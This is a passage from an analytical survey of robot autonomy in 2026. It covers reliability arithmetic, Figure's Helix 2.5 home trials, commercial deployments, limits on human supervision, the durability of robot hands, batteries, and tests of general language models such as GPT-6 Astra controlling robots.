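The survey's first main finding is that robots can work autonomously where the surroundings are controlled or small errors do no harm. A warehouse owner can fix the lighting, choose the shelves and keep people out of the robot's way. Nobody controls the seabed, but a drone that drifts slightly off course there can still film a pipe. Similarly, a robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course without harm, but it will miss a glass if its reach is off by the same distance. Most household work meets neither condition, because it requires precise contact with objects that move from day to day.

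The second finding is that the main bottleneck is transferring skills to new tasks, objects and places. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one place. That can be enough in a factory that does the same job for years, but there the robot competes with conventional machines built for that job, which are usually better at it. A robot that can put one particular pair of earphones into their case has little commercial value unless the skill carries over to other objects.

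Laundry and tidying were partial exceptions in February. Physical Intelligence had shown one model folding 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Another, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied unfamiliar bedrooms almost as well as a model trained in the test homes. Nobody had shown similar results for cooking or using a variety of kitchen appliances.

Rivière and Denain consider speed less important than transfer, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. This is convincing for a robot that takes three times as long as a person, since it would still do nearly seven hours of human work a day. A robot that takes ten times as long would do only two, so speed is still a serious limit outside the home for tasks such as folding jeans. Speed matters less in a home, where the owner can leave the robot to work unattended.

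### How small failures add up

If a task has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how the others went, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. In the earlier example of 50 steps at 99% each, that is about 60%. To finish the whole task 99% of the time, the robot would need to succeed at 99.98% of steps, or fail about once in 5,000.

The formula assumes that any failed step ruins the task. In practice, a robot that drops a sock can often pick it up again. Let *r* be the share of failed steps that the robot notices and puts right by itself. The chance of getting past each step is then

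*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

and the chance of finishing the task is that number to the power *n*. Recovery makes a large difference for a robot that gets 99% of its steps right the first time.

| Share of failed steps the robot puts right | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Half | 78% |
| Nine in ten | 95% |
| 99 in 100 | 99.5% |

A robot that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes leaves as many unrepaired as one that makes a tenth as many mistakes and can't repair any. This helps explain why developers put so much effort into teaching robots to recover. But the robot has to notice the mistake, retries take time, and some mistakes, like a broken glass or a burnt omelette, can't be repaired.

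Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, presented a humanoid that emptied a dishwasher, put the dishes away, reloaded the machine and started it. The robot performed 61 separate actions in four minutes with no human help, according to Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*. By the same arithmetic, a robot that succeeded at 99% of its actions and never recovered from a failure would complete such a run 54% of the time. At 95%, it would complete about one run in 23, and a team could still film a perfect run by trying repeatedly. The video therefore shows that the robot can do the whole job, but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed.

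### Thirty rented homes

Figure offered much better evidence for its next major model, Helix 2.5. The company's head, Adcock (2026), announced on September 17 that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there "without any new training". Figure had first trained the model on Index, its large collection of recordings of people at work.

The test covered three chores, with 140 attempts at each. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Figure's results, gives the rules. In the first chore, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket. In the second, it had to fold four towels and put them in a basket. In the third, it had to place two pillows and both upper corners of a duvet at the head of a bed and spread the duvet flat. Figure gave no credit for a partly finished chore and counted an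 attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. There were also time limits, such as one minute per toy and three minutes per towel.

Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a model that had the same design and the same training on the three chores but had never been trained on Index.

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
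| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the overall result without Index as 9%, but the counts in its chart come to 8%. The company ran the test itself, and 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) describes the evaluation as blind. The article also reports that Helix 2.5, with half as much practice data, did as well in these unfamiliar homes as Figure's previous model did at a single site where it had trained.

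Tidying toys had the lowest success rate, probably in part because it has the most steps. If there are 14 toys and each is equally hard, finishing 40% of the time means succeeding with about 94% of individual toys. The model without Index would have succeeded with about 81%. On that estimate, training on Index cut the failures per toy to about a third, which multiplied the success rate for the whole chore by eight. The same effect would help future models, but to finish the chore 99% of the time, a robot could fail with only about one toy in 1,400.

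The videos also show some recovery from mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a robot that missed the last item on the floor, changed its angle and tried again without help. Tidying the room took about a minute and a half, and folding four towels took more than five minutes.

Figure tested its model in homes, and with toys, towels and bedding, that had not appeared in the practice data for the chores. The results are hard to reconcile with competitors' claim, reported in 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), that the model does not generalize at all. But they only show transfer to new places and objects. Figure trained a separate version of the model for each chore, using recordings from other places, so the test provides no evidence that a robot could do a fourth chore without more training.

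Helix 2.5 is therefore real progress on the problem that Rivière and Denain thought most important, but it is still far from good enough to run unattended. In early 2026, Rintamaki predicted in *The One Nine Thesis* that robots could reach human speed and 90% reliability on general handling tasks by the end of the year. In September, Figure's robots were well short of both on only three chores. Performance may be worse across a wider range of housework. Stanford University's annual AI Index gave an 88% failure rate for household tasks, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*.

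Independent tests would help settle such disputes, but they are rare because someone has to own the robots and put everything back in place after each attempt (itcanthink, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*). In one shared test, RoboArena, volunteers compare two policies at a time, but some teams that signed up as judges often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. RoboArena turns the comparisons into a ranking like those used in chess. A ranking can show which policy is better but not how often it fails, which a buyer also needs to know.

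### Robots at work for paying customers

Commercial work is a harder test than a demonstration, because customers decide what the robot has to handle. In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two companies that use its models. The first, Weave, has robots in a San Francisco laundromat that fold T-shirts, long-sleeved tops, shorts and trousers of all sizes, a more varied mix than DYNA's towels. When a robot has trouble with a garment, a remote worker steps in. Adding Weave's own recordings to the model's early training halved the number of interventions per load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%.

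The other company, Ultra, packs online orders in warehouses. Its robots handle many types of items and soft packaging that changes shape, and remote staff help when the model gets stuck. Ultra released a continuous video of a robot working a full shift at "96.4% autonomy", but it doesn't define the term. If it uses Weave's measure, the share of total time in which the robot works without help, a person was in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If it means the share of orders packed without help, the robot needed far more help. The video also covers only one shift, which the company chose to publish.

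By October the range of work was much wider. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that loads material into a dump truck on a commercial job with nobody in the cab. Other companies are using Physical Intelligence's models in kitchens, on farms and in factories. A start-up called Almond spent four days adapting a model so that its two-armed robot could smooth the rough edges of spacers, which are parts of the robot itself. In each case the developers collected demonstrations, trained the model, watched it fail and used the failures to decide what to record next. Physical Intelligence gives no success rates for any of these jobs, so they are better evidence of the range of work robots can attempt than of how well they do it.

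Humanoids are also moving into industry beyond CATL. *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (New Market Pitch, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' Digit had carried more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract by April 2026. Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026). Neither number measures how often people had to step in. CATL's claim of 99% is more informative, but it covers one operation on a production line that the company controls.

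### How many robots can one person look after?

A robot doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, as long as one person can look after many robots. The largest number of robots that one person can cover is

60 / (items per hour × share that fail × minutes per intervention)

Suppose a packing robot handles 165 items an hour, which is within the range on Ultra's chart, and each failure takes a remote worker two minutes to fix. At a 99% success rate, the robot fails 1.65 times an hour and needs 3.3 minutes of help each hour, so one person can cover at most 18 robots. At 99.9%, the limit is about 180.

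| Success per item | Robots per person, at most | People busy at any moment with a billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| 96.4% | 5 | 198 million |
| 99% | 18 | 55 million |
| 99.9% | 180 | 5.5 million |
| 99.99% | 1,800 | 550,000 |

The first row treats Ultra's 96.4% as a share of items. If it were a share of time, one person could cover 27 robots instead of five, so a buyer should ask which measure a company is using.

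The last column assumes that all billion robots are working at once, and it counts posts rather than employees. Filling each post day and night takes about four people working 40 hours a week, so at 99.9% the fleet would need roughly 23 million employees. That is a large workforce, but it is small compared with the work of a billion robots, so supervision alone would not stop the fleet from growing. At 99% the fleet would need about 230 million employees, and finding and training that many would be a serious obstacle to growth within a few years.

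These limits are optimistic. They hold only if the robot notices every failure, but an item in the wrong box may go unnoticed until a customer complains. They also require the supervisor to be busy all the time. If calls come at random and last two minutes on average, about three of the 18 robots would be standing still at any moment, waiting for help or receiving it. With 12 robots per person, only about one would be standing still. Large teams of supervisors who share calls can get closer to the limit, because it is unusual for many robots to get stuck at once.

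The assumed two minutes of help per failure matters as much as the success rate. If a person had to spend ten minutes fixing each problem in person, they could cover only 36 robots at a 99.9% success rate, down from 180. Slower work raises the limit, because a robot that attempts fewer tasks per hour also fails less often per hour. Helix 2.5 takes about five minutes to fold a batch of four towels and fails 38% of the time, but one person could still cover six robots if two minutes of remote help were enough to rescue each failed batch. That assumption is generous, because the helper might have to fold several of the towels.

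An AI model might also be able to take the human helper's place. Anthropic has tested general AI models as supervisors that watch a robot's policy and overrule it when they predict a movement will fail. The strongest models help on tasks the policy can't do alone, but even the best make results slightly worse on tasks it can already do. If an AI supervisor could handle nine in ten requests for help, robots with a 99% success rate would need no more human helpers than robots with a 99.9% rate without one.

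## Are hands, joints and batteries good enough for round-the-clock work?

A robot needs durable hardware however good its control policy is. Industrial arms with simple grippers have worked in factories for about sixty years, but human-like hands are much less durable. Brooks wrote in September 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industry. A year later Tesla, which hopes to build millions of humanoids, still considered the hand of its Optimus robot an unsolved problem.

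### Why hands are hard to build

*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) surveys more than 40 robot hands and finds that the most advanced are converging on 20 to 22 independent movements, such as bending one joint or spreading two fingers. Hands are commonly driven in one of three ways. Some makers put a small motor, often only 6 to 8 millimetres wide, at every joint. This gives precise control, but the motors are weak and heat builds up inside the hand. Others put larger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables called tendons. Tendons rub, stretch and go slack, so the same motor position may not always give the same finger position. Simpler hands use about six motors and rigid rods that bend several joints together. They are cheap, strong and durable, but can't do much to reposition an object they are holding.

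Optimus's hands use tendons, and patent analyses that Pei cites describe 25 actuators in each forearm for a hand with 22 movements. On Tesla's earnings call in October 2026, an Optimus engineer called the hand one of the hardest parts of the hardware. Tesla CEO Elon Musk said the fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and that they can't heal like skin (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

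The hands are also hard to assemble. *Elon Musk Wants To Build 20,000 Optimus Robots A Week* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that people still fit more than 100 screws and small parts into each hand. This detail comes from The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, and Tesla has not confirmed it.

A simpler hand would avoid some of this trouble, but it would hold objects less reliably. Xiaomi, which makes a hand with 21 movements, analysed 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 movements held objects stably 15–38% more often than hands with 6 to 15. Going beyond 23 movements added little.

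Precision is less of a problem. *Design and Validation of an Antagonistic Tendon-Driven Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) reports that the hand's joints returned to the same position to within 0.15 millimetres. Brooks quotes a guess by Benjie Holson, the roboticist who devised the Robot Olympics, that robots trained on demonstrations work to within one to three centimetres. That is around a hundred times coarser than the hand's joints, so most of the error probably came from perception and control. Better policies could therefore make existing hands work much more precisely. CATL's humanoids must already be far more precise than Holson's guess, because they plug in battery connectors.

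Fingertip strength varies widely among robot hands. The same tendon-driven hand pressed with up to 29 newtons at a fingertip, about the weight of three kilograms. Another hand in Pei's survey formed all 33 standard human grasps, but the peak force at its fingertips averaged only about 2 newtons, the weight of a large apple. A video of a hand forming every grasp is therefore weak evidence that it can open a jar. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) proposes more demanding tests, such as opening and closing the hand six times a second and controlling a force of less than one newton.

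### Brooks's argument about touch

Before machine learning succeeded at recognising speech, labelling images and generating text, Brooks argues, engineers had put each kind of data into a form that kept what matters to people. Speech software, for example, splits sound into frequency bands using methods that grew out of compressing voices for the telephone network. Touch has no such history, because people have never developed a technology for recording it, sending it elsewhere and playing it back.

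He then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles and takes four times as long.

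Tesla and Figure planned to train their humanoids on video of people working, which does not record forces. Brooks concluded that the robots would not learn dexterity that way, and that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

The match experiment shows that touch is very useful, but the woman did eventually light the match, and the rest of her hand could still feel. One reader pointed out that Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that factory work and nursing demand a very different level of dexterity. His best example is reaching into a bag and finding the right object without looking. A camera in the palm, like the one in Figure's hand, might help with some such tasks, but its view would often be poor.

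Some later results count against Brooks. He cited Holson's challenges as tasks that any eight-year-old can do and a humanoid would need to do. Physical Intelligence's robots have since completed several of them using only cameras, though not reliably.

Researchers have also begun to collect touch data. Pei describes a model, FTP-1, that trained on about 3,000 hours of it from 21 kinds of sensor. That is less than 1% of the half a million hours used to train Generalist's GEN-1. Another model, UVTA, learned from recordings of people's touch and hand movements. It succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 29% for the best rival that used both vision and touch, and was still improving at 1,000 demonstrations per task. Brooks therefore seems to be right that touch data help, although they are no longer completely lacking.

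Touch sensors also wear out, because they have to press against whatever the robot handles, thousands of times a day. One solution is to keep the electronics separate from a soft magnetic skin, so that a technician can replace just the skin. Sensors from different makers also produce different signals. In one project, a robot learned to screw in light bulbs from people wearing sensor gloves, but average success fell to 28% when researchers left out the step that matched the glove's signals to the robot's. But robots may need far fewer sensors than people have. Researchers cut one hand's array from 92 sensors to 21 and kept 93% of its performance.

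### How far hooks, grippers and tools can go

Binder argues that simple hardware is enough if the controller is intelligent. His examples are remote manipulators, prosthetic hooks, simple grippers and tools fixed directly to robot arms.

Pei describes a recent feasibility study in which a remotely steered humanoid with a commercial six-motor hand removed gallbladders from live pigs. But steering a robot remotely is usually slow, and it works worst for tasks that depend on contact. In one study, a system that controlled a robot hand by tracking the operator's fingers with a camera never succeeded at wiping a whiteboard or typing.

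The hooks are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, and amputees have farmed and welded with them. This is good evidence that many jobs don't require five fingers. However, many wearers also have a natural hand, and they can feel the cable's pull through the harness. Binder gives no speeds. A farmer can also arrange the work around a hook, but an employer would compare a robot with a worker who has two good hands.

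The evidence is strongest for simple grippers. GEN-1 reached 99% at folding boxes and packing phones with pincers, and Physical Intelligence's laundry-folding robots also use grippers. But simple grippers can do a narrower range of tasks. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 different two-jawed grippers, which suggests that no single one suits every job. Pei cites a review of 125 papers, which concluded that copying human anatomy doesn't help a hand move objects within its grip, but that more complex mechanisms can do a wider range of tasks.

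A robot with a tool fixed to its arm doesn't need fingers to hold it, and a quick-change coupling lets one arm use several tools. Pei proposes a restaurant robot with a dexterous hand on one arm and, on the other, a gripper that can take a spoon, tongs or a scraper. The dexterous hand would wear out more slowly because it would do only the steps that need it, such as tearing open sachets. This suits a kitchen or factory where somebody can prepare the tools in advance, but is much less convenient for a robot that has to repair a different house every day.

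Brooks and Binder disagree less about hands than they appear to. Brooks rejects the claim that humanoids will take over existing jobs without any changes to the work, and his company makes wheeled warehouse robots. Binder expects factories to adapt their tools and processes to machines. If they do, most of a billion robots could work without human-like hands. But redesigning the work would take time, which the fastest forecasts don't clearly allow for.

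### How long does a hand last?

According to Pei, a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, while leading hands are rated for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles. Some popular hands reportedly fail after about 50 grasps of a five-kilogram object.

Researchers' own tests are mostly short. *MIDAS Hand* (2026) describes two hours of continuous grasping. *PHD-Hand* (2026) reports about 200 hours of tests on one prototype and leaves fatigue in its flexible rods for later study. In the longest run, reported in *Aero Hand Open* (2026), a hand opened and closed more than 400,000 times over about 90 hours without a cable breaking. The table converts cycles into days of warehouse work, assuming 9,000 grasps a day.

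| Hand or target | Cycles | Days of warehouse work |
|---|---|---|
| *MIDAS Hand*, two-hour test | 5,143 | 0.6 |
| ORCA, tested without failure | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Wuji Hand, maker's claim | 300,000 | 33 |
| *Aero Hand Open*, tested without cable failure | 400,000 | 44 |
| Top rating among leading hands | 500,000 | 56 |
| Pei's minimum for industry | 1,000,000 | 111 |
| One year of work | 3,285,000 | 365 |

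These figures are not measured lifetimes. A hand that survives a test may last much longer, but one that lifts heavy boxes will wear faster than one that opens and closes empty. Even a hand that lasted a million cycles would wear out in less than four months in a busy warehouse.

Musk expressed a similar worry on Tesla's October call, saying the company had to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use. He gave no measured lifetime, but he would have had no reason to mention a month if the robot reliably ran for years. The engineer also raised concerns about the reliability of custom gears. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the hand remains the hardest to get right, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*.

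The Optimus robots Tesla was building in September were not the version it plans to sell, which must pass stricter durability tests. The ones working in its factories stayed in supervised areas, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. Most of a large production line is already in place, but Musk expected deliveries to other companies to begin only around the end of 2027 and told investors not to expect large sales that year. *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) reports that in December he said again that a useful Optimus would be in production at scale by late 2027, but did not say how many robots Tesla would build.

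Figure has had similar trouble. During its trial at a BMW factory, the forearm was the part of the robot that failed most often.

Some designers try to make damage less serious instead of preventing it. ORCA's finger joints pop out of place before they break, and another research hand has tendons with quick-release connectors. Aero Hand Open costs about $314 in parts, and owners can 3D-print a replacement for any broken structural part. If durable fingers prove hard to make, cheap hands that a technician can change in minutes may allow robots to work long days sooner.

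### Falling over

Legged robots pose a danger that wheeled robots mostly don't. Brooks explains that humanoids balance by making rapid corrections with powerful motors. If a correction fails, the legs can swing fast enough to injure somebody nearby.

People who have stood next to a small humanoid may underestimate the danger of a large one. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth makes it eight times as heavy, and Brooks estimates that its movements then take eight times the energy. A fall releases 16 times as much energy, because the extra weight also drops from twice the height. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

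A commenter on the essay, apparently from Agility Robotics, replied that factories already accept robots in areas separated from people. The commenter expected a robot safe enough to work outside such areas in about two years, but Brooks doubted this. Humanoids kept apart from people could do a good deal of factory work, but they could not help an elderly person out of bed. A walking robot can also fall if it loses power, whereas a wheeled one would normally just stop.

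### Batteries and heat

Most robots run for one to eight hours on a charge, depending on how hard they work, according to Barone, who writes an investment newsletter. A humanoid recently completed an eight-hour shift at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany.

A robot that runs for *R* hours and then charges for *C* hours can work for *R* / (*R* + *C*) of the day. With two hours of running and one of charging, it can work 16 hours a day. If the robot or a person could swap the battery in three minutes, it could work more than 23 hours, but it would need about 12 swaps a day. The owner would also need three batteries for every two robots, because each battery spends an hour charging for every two hours in use. An arm that stays in one place can plug into the mains, so batteries limit only robots that move around.

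Heat limits how hard a robot can work between charges. An electric motor that holds up a weight draws current and gets hot even when nothing moves. The tiny motors in a finger have little metal to absorb the heat, so a hand may be able to grip hard for a few seconds but not for an hour. Driving the fingers with tendons can help. In *CRAFT* (2026), a tendon-driven hand gripped a five-pound (2.3 kg) dumbbell for an hour. Friction in the tendons acted as a brake and reduced the load on the motors, though it also makes fingers harder to control precisely.

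### What round-the-clock work demands

The share of time for which a machine is in working order is called its availability:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

Repair time here includes waiting for a technician and for parts.

| Average time between failures | 30-minute repair | 4-hour repair | 3-day repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98.0% | 85.7% | 25.0% |
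| 200 hours | 99.8% | 98.0% | 73.5% |
| 30 days | 99.9% | 99.4% | 90.9% |
| 1 year | 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.2% |

For the restaurant robot, Pei proposes an availability of about 98% and hundreds of hours between failures. A robot that fails every 200 hours would meet the availability target if repairs took four hours on average, and so would one that fails every day if repairs took half an hour. A robot that breaks down every month could be available more than 99% of the time if spare parts were nearby.

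Robots can therefore lose more working time to their batteries than to breakdowns. A robot with 98% availability and the two-hour battery described above would work under 16 hours a day if it had to stop to charge, but almost 23 hours with quick swaps. Many estimates of what robots could do assume a 20-hour day, which is realistic for a mobile robot only if its battery lasts a long time or is quick to change.

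Hands make long gaps between failures much harder to achieve because they contain so many parts. If a machine stops whenever any one of *n* similar parts fails, and the parts fail at random, its average time between failures is that of a single part divided by *n*. Optimus's two forearms contain 50 actuators. For these to cause only one failure a month, each actuator would have to average 36,000 hours between failures, or about four years of continuous running. The six actuators of an ordinary industrial arm, if equally reliable, would cause a failure only once every eight months. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Optimus, since a robot with a weak little finger could often keep working. But Tesla would still need excellent actuators just to exceed the one month that Musk mentioned.

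Even robots with high availability could need a lot of repair work and spare parts if they failed often. If a billion robots each broke down once a month, the fleet would have about 1.4 million breakdowns an hour. If each repair took a technician four hours, 5.6 million technicians would be busy at any moment, and covering every shift would take about 23 million employees until robots could do the repairs. If each repair were instead a half-hour hand swap, about three million employees would be enough. But if every breakdown used up one hand, the fleet would need about 12 billion new hands a year, and market trackers cited by Pei expect China to sell about 70,000 in 2026.

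## Would much better general AI solve robot control quickly?

When a computer beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, a person had to move its pieces. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already written in 1988 that computers could match adults at board games and intelligence tests but were far behind a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives the later example of language models that could solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't write down the answer with a pencil.

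Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing, walking and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these skills until they feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is much newer, so people are slow and error-prone at it, which makes human performance easier for a machine to beat. If he is right, an AI could become very good at mathematics without getting any better at picking up a cup.

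There are reasons not to treat the paradox as a law. People remember the examples that fit it and forget the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. The explanation also applies best to skills that engineers try to program by hand. A network that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to work out how evolution solved the problem, and such networks have become very good at recognising faces and objects, skills that evolution also took a long time to refine. The paradox is a fair summary of the history of robotics, but forecasters can't use it to predict how long the gap will last.

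### Does remote work already require the skills of a robot?

Binder reaches the opposite conclusion to Moravec and expects an AI that can do every remote job to be able to run a robot too. This expectation helps with forecasting only if ordinary remote work requires real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, so that an AI trained for office work would learn those skills.

An AI that could do most remote work would plausibly be good at spatial reasoning and physical prediction, since a mechanical engineer, for example, has to know whether two gears will mesh. It is more doubtful that it would be good at real-time control. An engineer can think for ten minutes without the part on the screen moving, and an animator has to make a falling glass look right but doesn't have to catch one. Some remote jobs, such as flying drones, do happen in real time, but an AI could do most remote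 work without being able to do those.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good test of this premise. It is a general language model that OpenAI advertised mainly for computer work, including three-dimensional design. Its skill at design made people wonder whether it could also control robots, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and by its fifth attempt it had painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge.

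*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the model more systematically, on 42 simulated tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark. At each turn, the model received three camera images and the positions of the arms, and replied with a target position for one or both grippers. Ordinary software moved the arms there before the next turn. Each attempt allowed up to 100 turns.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22% of 2,100 attempts, ahead of all 40 specialised robot policies on the leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9% with the same software. The language models had one advantage over the specialised policies, a written description of each task. Even so, a model sold for computer work beat policies trained on robot data, as one would expect from Binder's argument.

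Its strengths were uneven, though. It pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.7% for the best specialised policy, but it never inserted tubes into a rack, which one specialised policy did in 59% of attempts. Tests on real robots show the same pattern. The table combines results from 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) and a joint research team's report, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026).

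| Task for GPT-6 Astra on a real robot | Successes |
|---|---|
| Putting a block in a bowl | 19 of 20 |
| Picking up and placing other rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth with one arm | 2 of 4 |
| Finding things while driving around a room | 9 of 23 |
| Fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot | 2 of 20 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) examined where such attempts go wrong. GPT-6 Astra stated its intention before each movement, and an AI critic then compared the intention with the outcome. Most failures were missed grasps, poor alignment or collisions. Only 0.2% of failed movements involved the wrong object, category or order. This figure slightly understates errors of judgement, because it excludes movements that matched a mistaken intention. The model was also good at recovering from failures, an ability that policies trained by imitation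 often lack. About half of its successful attempts included at least one failed movement that it later corrected.

Some of the missing physical knowledge seems easy to supply. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes another test, in which a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When instructed to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

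Real-time control was much worse. When someone let GPT-6 Astra steer a four-legged robot's walk at 50 commands a second, the attempt lasted five seconds. On a humanoid, the joint team found that the model spent about 90% of each run thinking and took over an hour to complete a single handling task. The team also built a simulated kitchen in which time keeps passing while the model thinks. The model correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but it did so 90 seconds later, when the egg was already charred.

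Binder's premise therefore holds for spatial reasoning and partly for physical prediction, but it has so far failed for real-time control. Faster computing would help with real-time control, as would leaving fast movements to a separate program, which most teams now do.

### Why physical work might still come later

Forethought expects AI to automate physical work after thinking work. It argues that, compared with physical tasks, the most important thinking tasks, such as AI research, are less varied, have far more data available to companies, and avoid real-world frictions.

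GPT-6 Astra weakens the argument about data, because the joint team used it to control eight different robot set-ups without training it for any of them. Still, giving it recorded demonstrations beforehand raised its success rate on four simulated humanoid tasks from 71% to 91%. The benefit shrank as the tasks became less like the demonstrations, so the wide range of physical work is still a problem.

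The evidence so far best supports the argument about friction. In simulation, the joint team gave GPT-6 Astra ten times the usual number of steps, and its success rate on RoboDojo roughly tripled, to 82%. It could keep trying because a failed grasp carried no penalty and the simulator paused while the model processed its next step. On real robots, contact with a table triggered safety stops that usually ended the trial. One robot hand reached 62 °C after repeated grasps and had to pause, and an overheated torso ended both attempts to collect flowers. Zhang and colleagues' real-robot tests damaged equipment.

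These are good reasons to expect a delay, but we can't tell from them how long it will be. Forethought wrote in May 2025, when general language models could barely control a robot. The pace of progress since then is the best evidence of the delay's length.

### Ninefold in three months

Playground is a company that ranks robot policies and offers to evaluate models for their developers. Its Robot Intelligence Index draws on results from many benchmarks to give each policy a single rating, on a scale like the one used for chess players. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark:

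odds = 10^(lead / 400)

π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, has a rating of about 1,250. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, has 2,051. The difference of about 800 points gives it odds of about 100 to 1.

| Measure | August 2025 to August 2026 | The next three months |
|---|---|---|
| Leading policy's odds | Rose 2.4-fold | Rose more than 9-fold |
| Leading policy's odds on precision tasks | No measurable progress | Rose 21-fold |
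| Share of tasks the best policy completes at least 80% of the time | 17% to 25% | 25% to 43% |

The last row covers five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025. Nine of the ten highest-rated policies in November were less than three months old. Two general language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, ranked first and second. Models built specifically for robots improved only at the slower pace of the previous two years.

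Playground calculates that the leader's odds have doubled about every five weeks since September, compared with every five months before that. This is weak evidence of a steady trend because it depends on very few models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra together added 281 rating points in eight days, which raised the odds fivefold and made up nearly three-quarters of the three-month gain.

### What a gain in odds means

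The index measures how likely one policy is to score higher than another. If one policy succeeded at 3% of tasks on every benchmark and another at 2%, the first would win every comparison despite failing at 97% of tasks. A ninefold rise in the odds of scoring higher therefore doesn't mean that robots succeed nine times as often.

It wouldn't mean that, even if the odds were the ratio of successes to failures at finishing a task. A robot that succeeds half the time has odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by nine gives nine successes for every failure, a 90% success rate.

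| Success rate before | After a 9-fold rise in the odds of success | After a 21-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 18% |
| 10% | 50% | 70% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% |

The same gain can make a mediocre robot useful but leave a very poor one only slightly better. Raising a robot's success rate from 90% to 98.8% adds only 8.8 percentage points, but it removes 88% of the failures that cost an employer money.

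A separate test on real robots allows a rough comparison between the index and success rates. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, has two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time two months later. The odds of success rose 2.9-fold, compared with about sixfold for the same two models in Playground's index. The newer model also tied a knot, and it unfolded a T-shirt after models had failed at that task in all 143 earlier attempts.

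Playground has a commercial interest in a leaderboard that changes quickly, because that gives developers more reason to pay for evaluations. But XDOF's result confirms that the recent progress is real and extends to physical robots.

### Slow, expensive and mostly unsolved

But Playground also reports that the best language model fully finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks in a version of RoboDojo that uses real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing.

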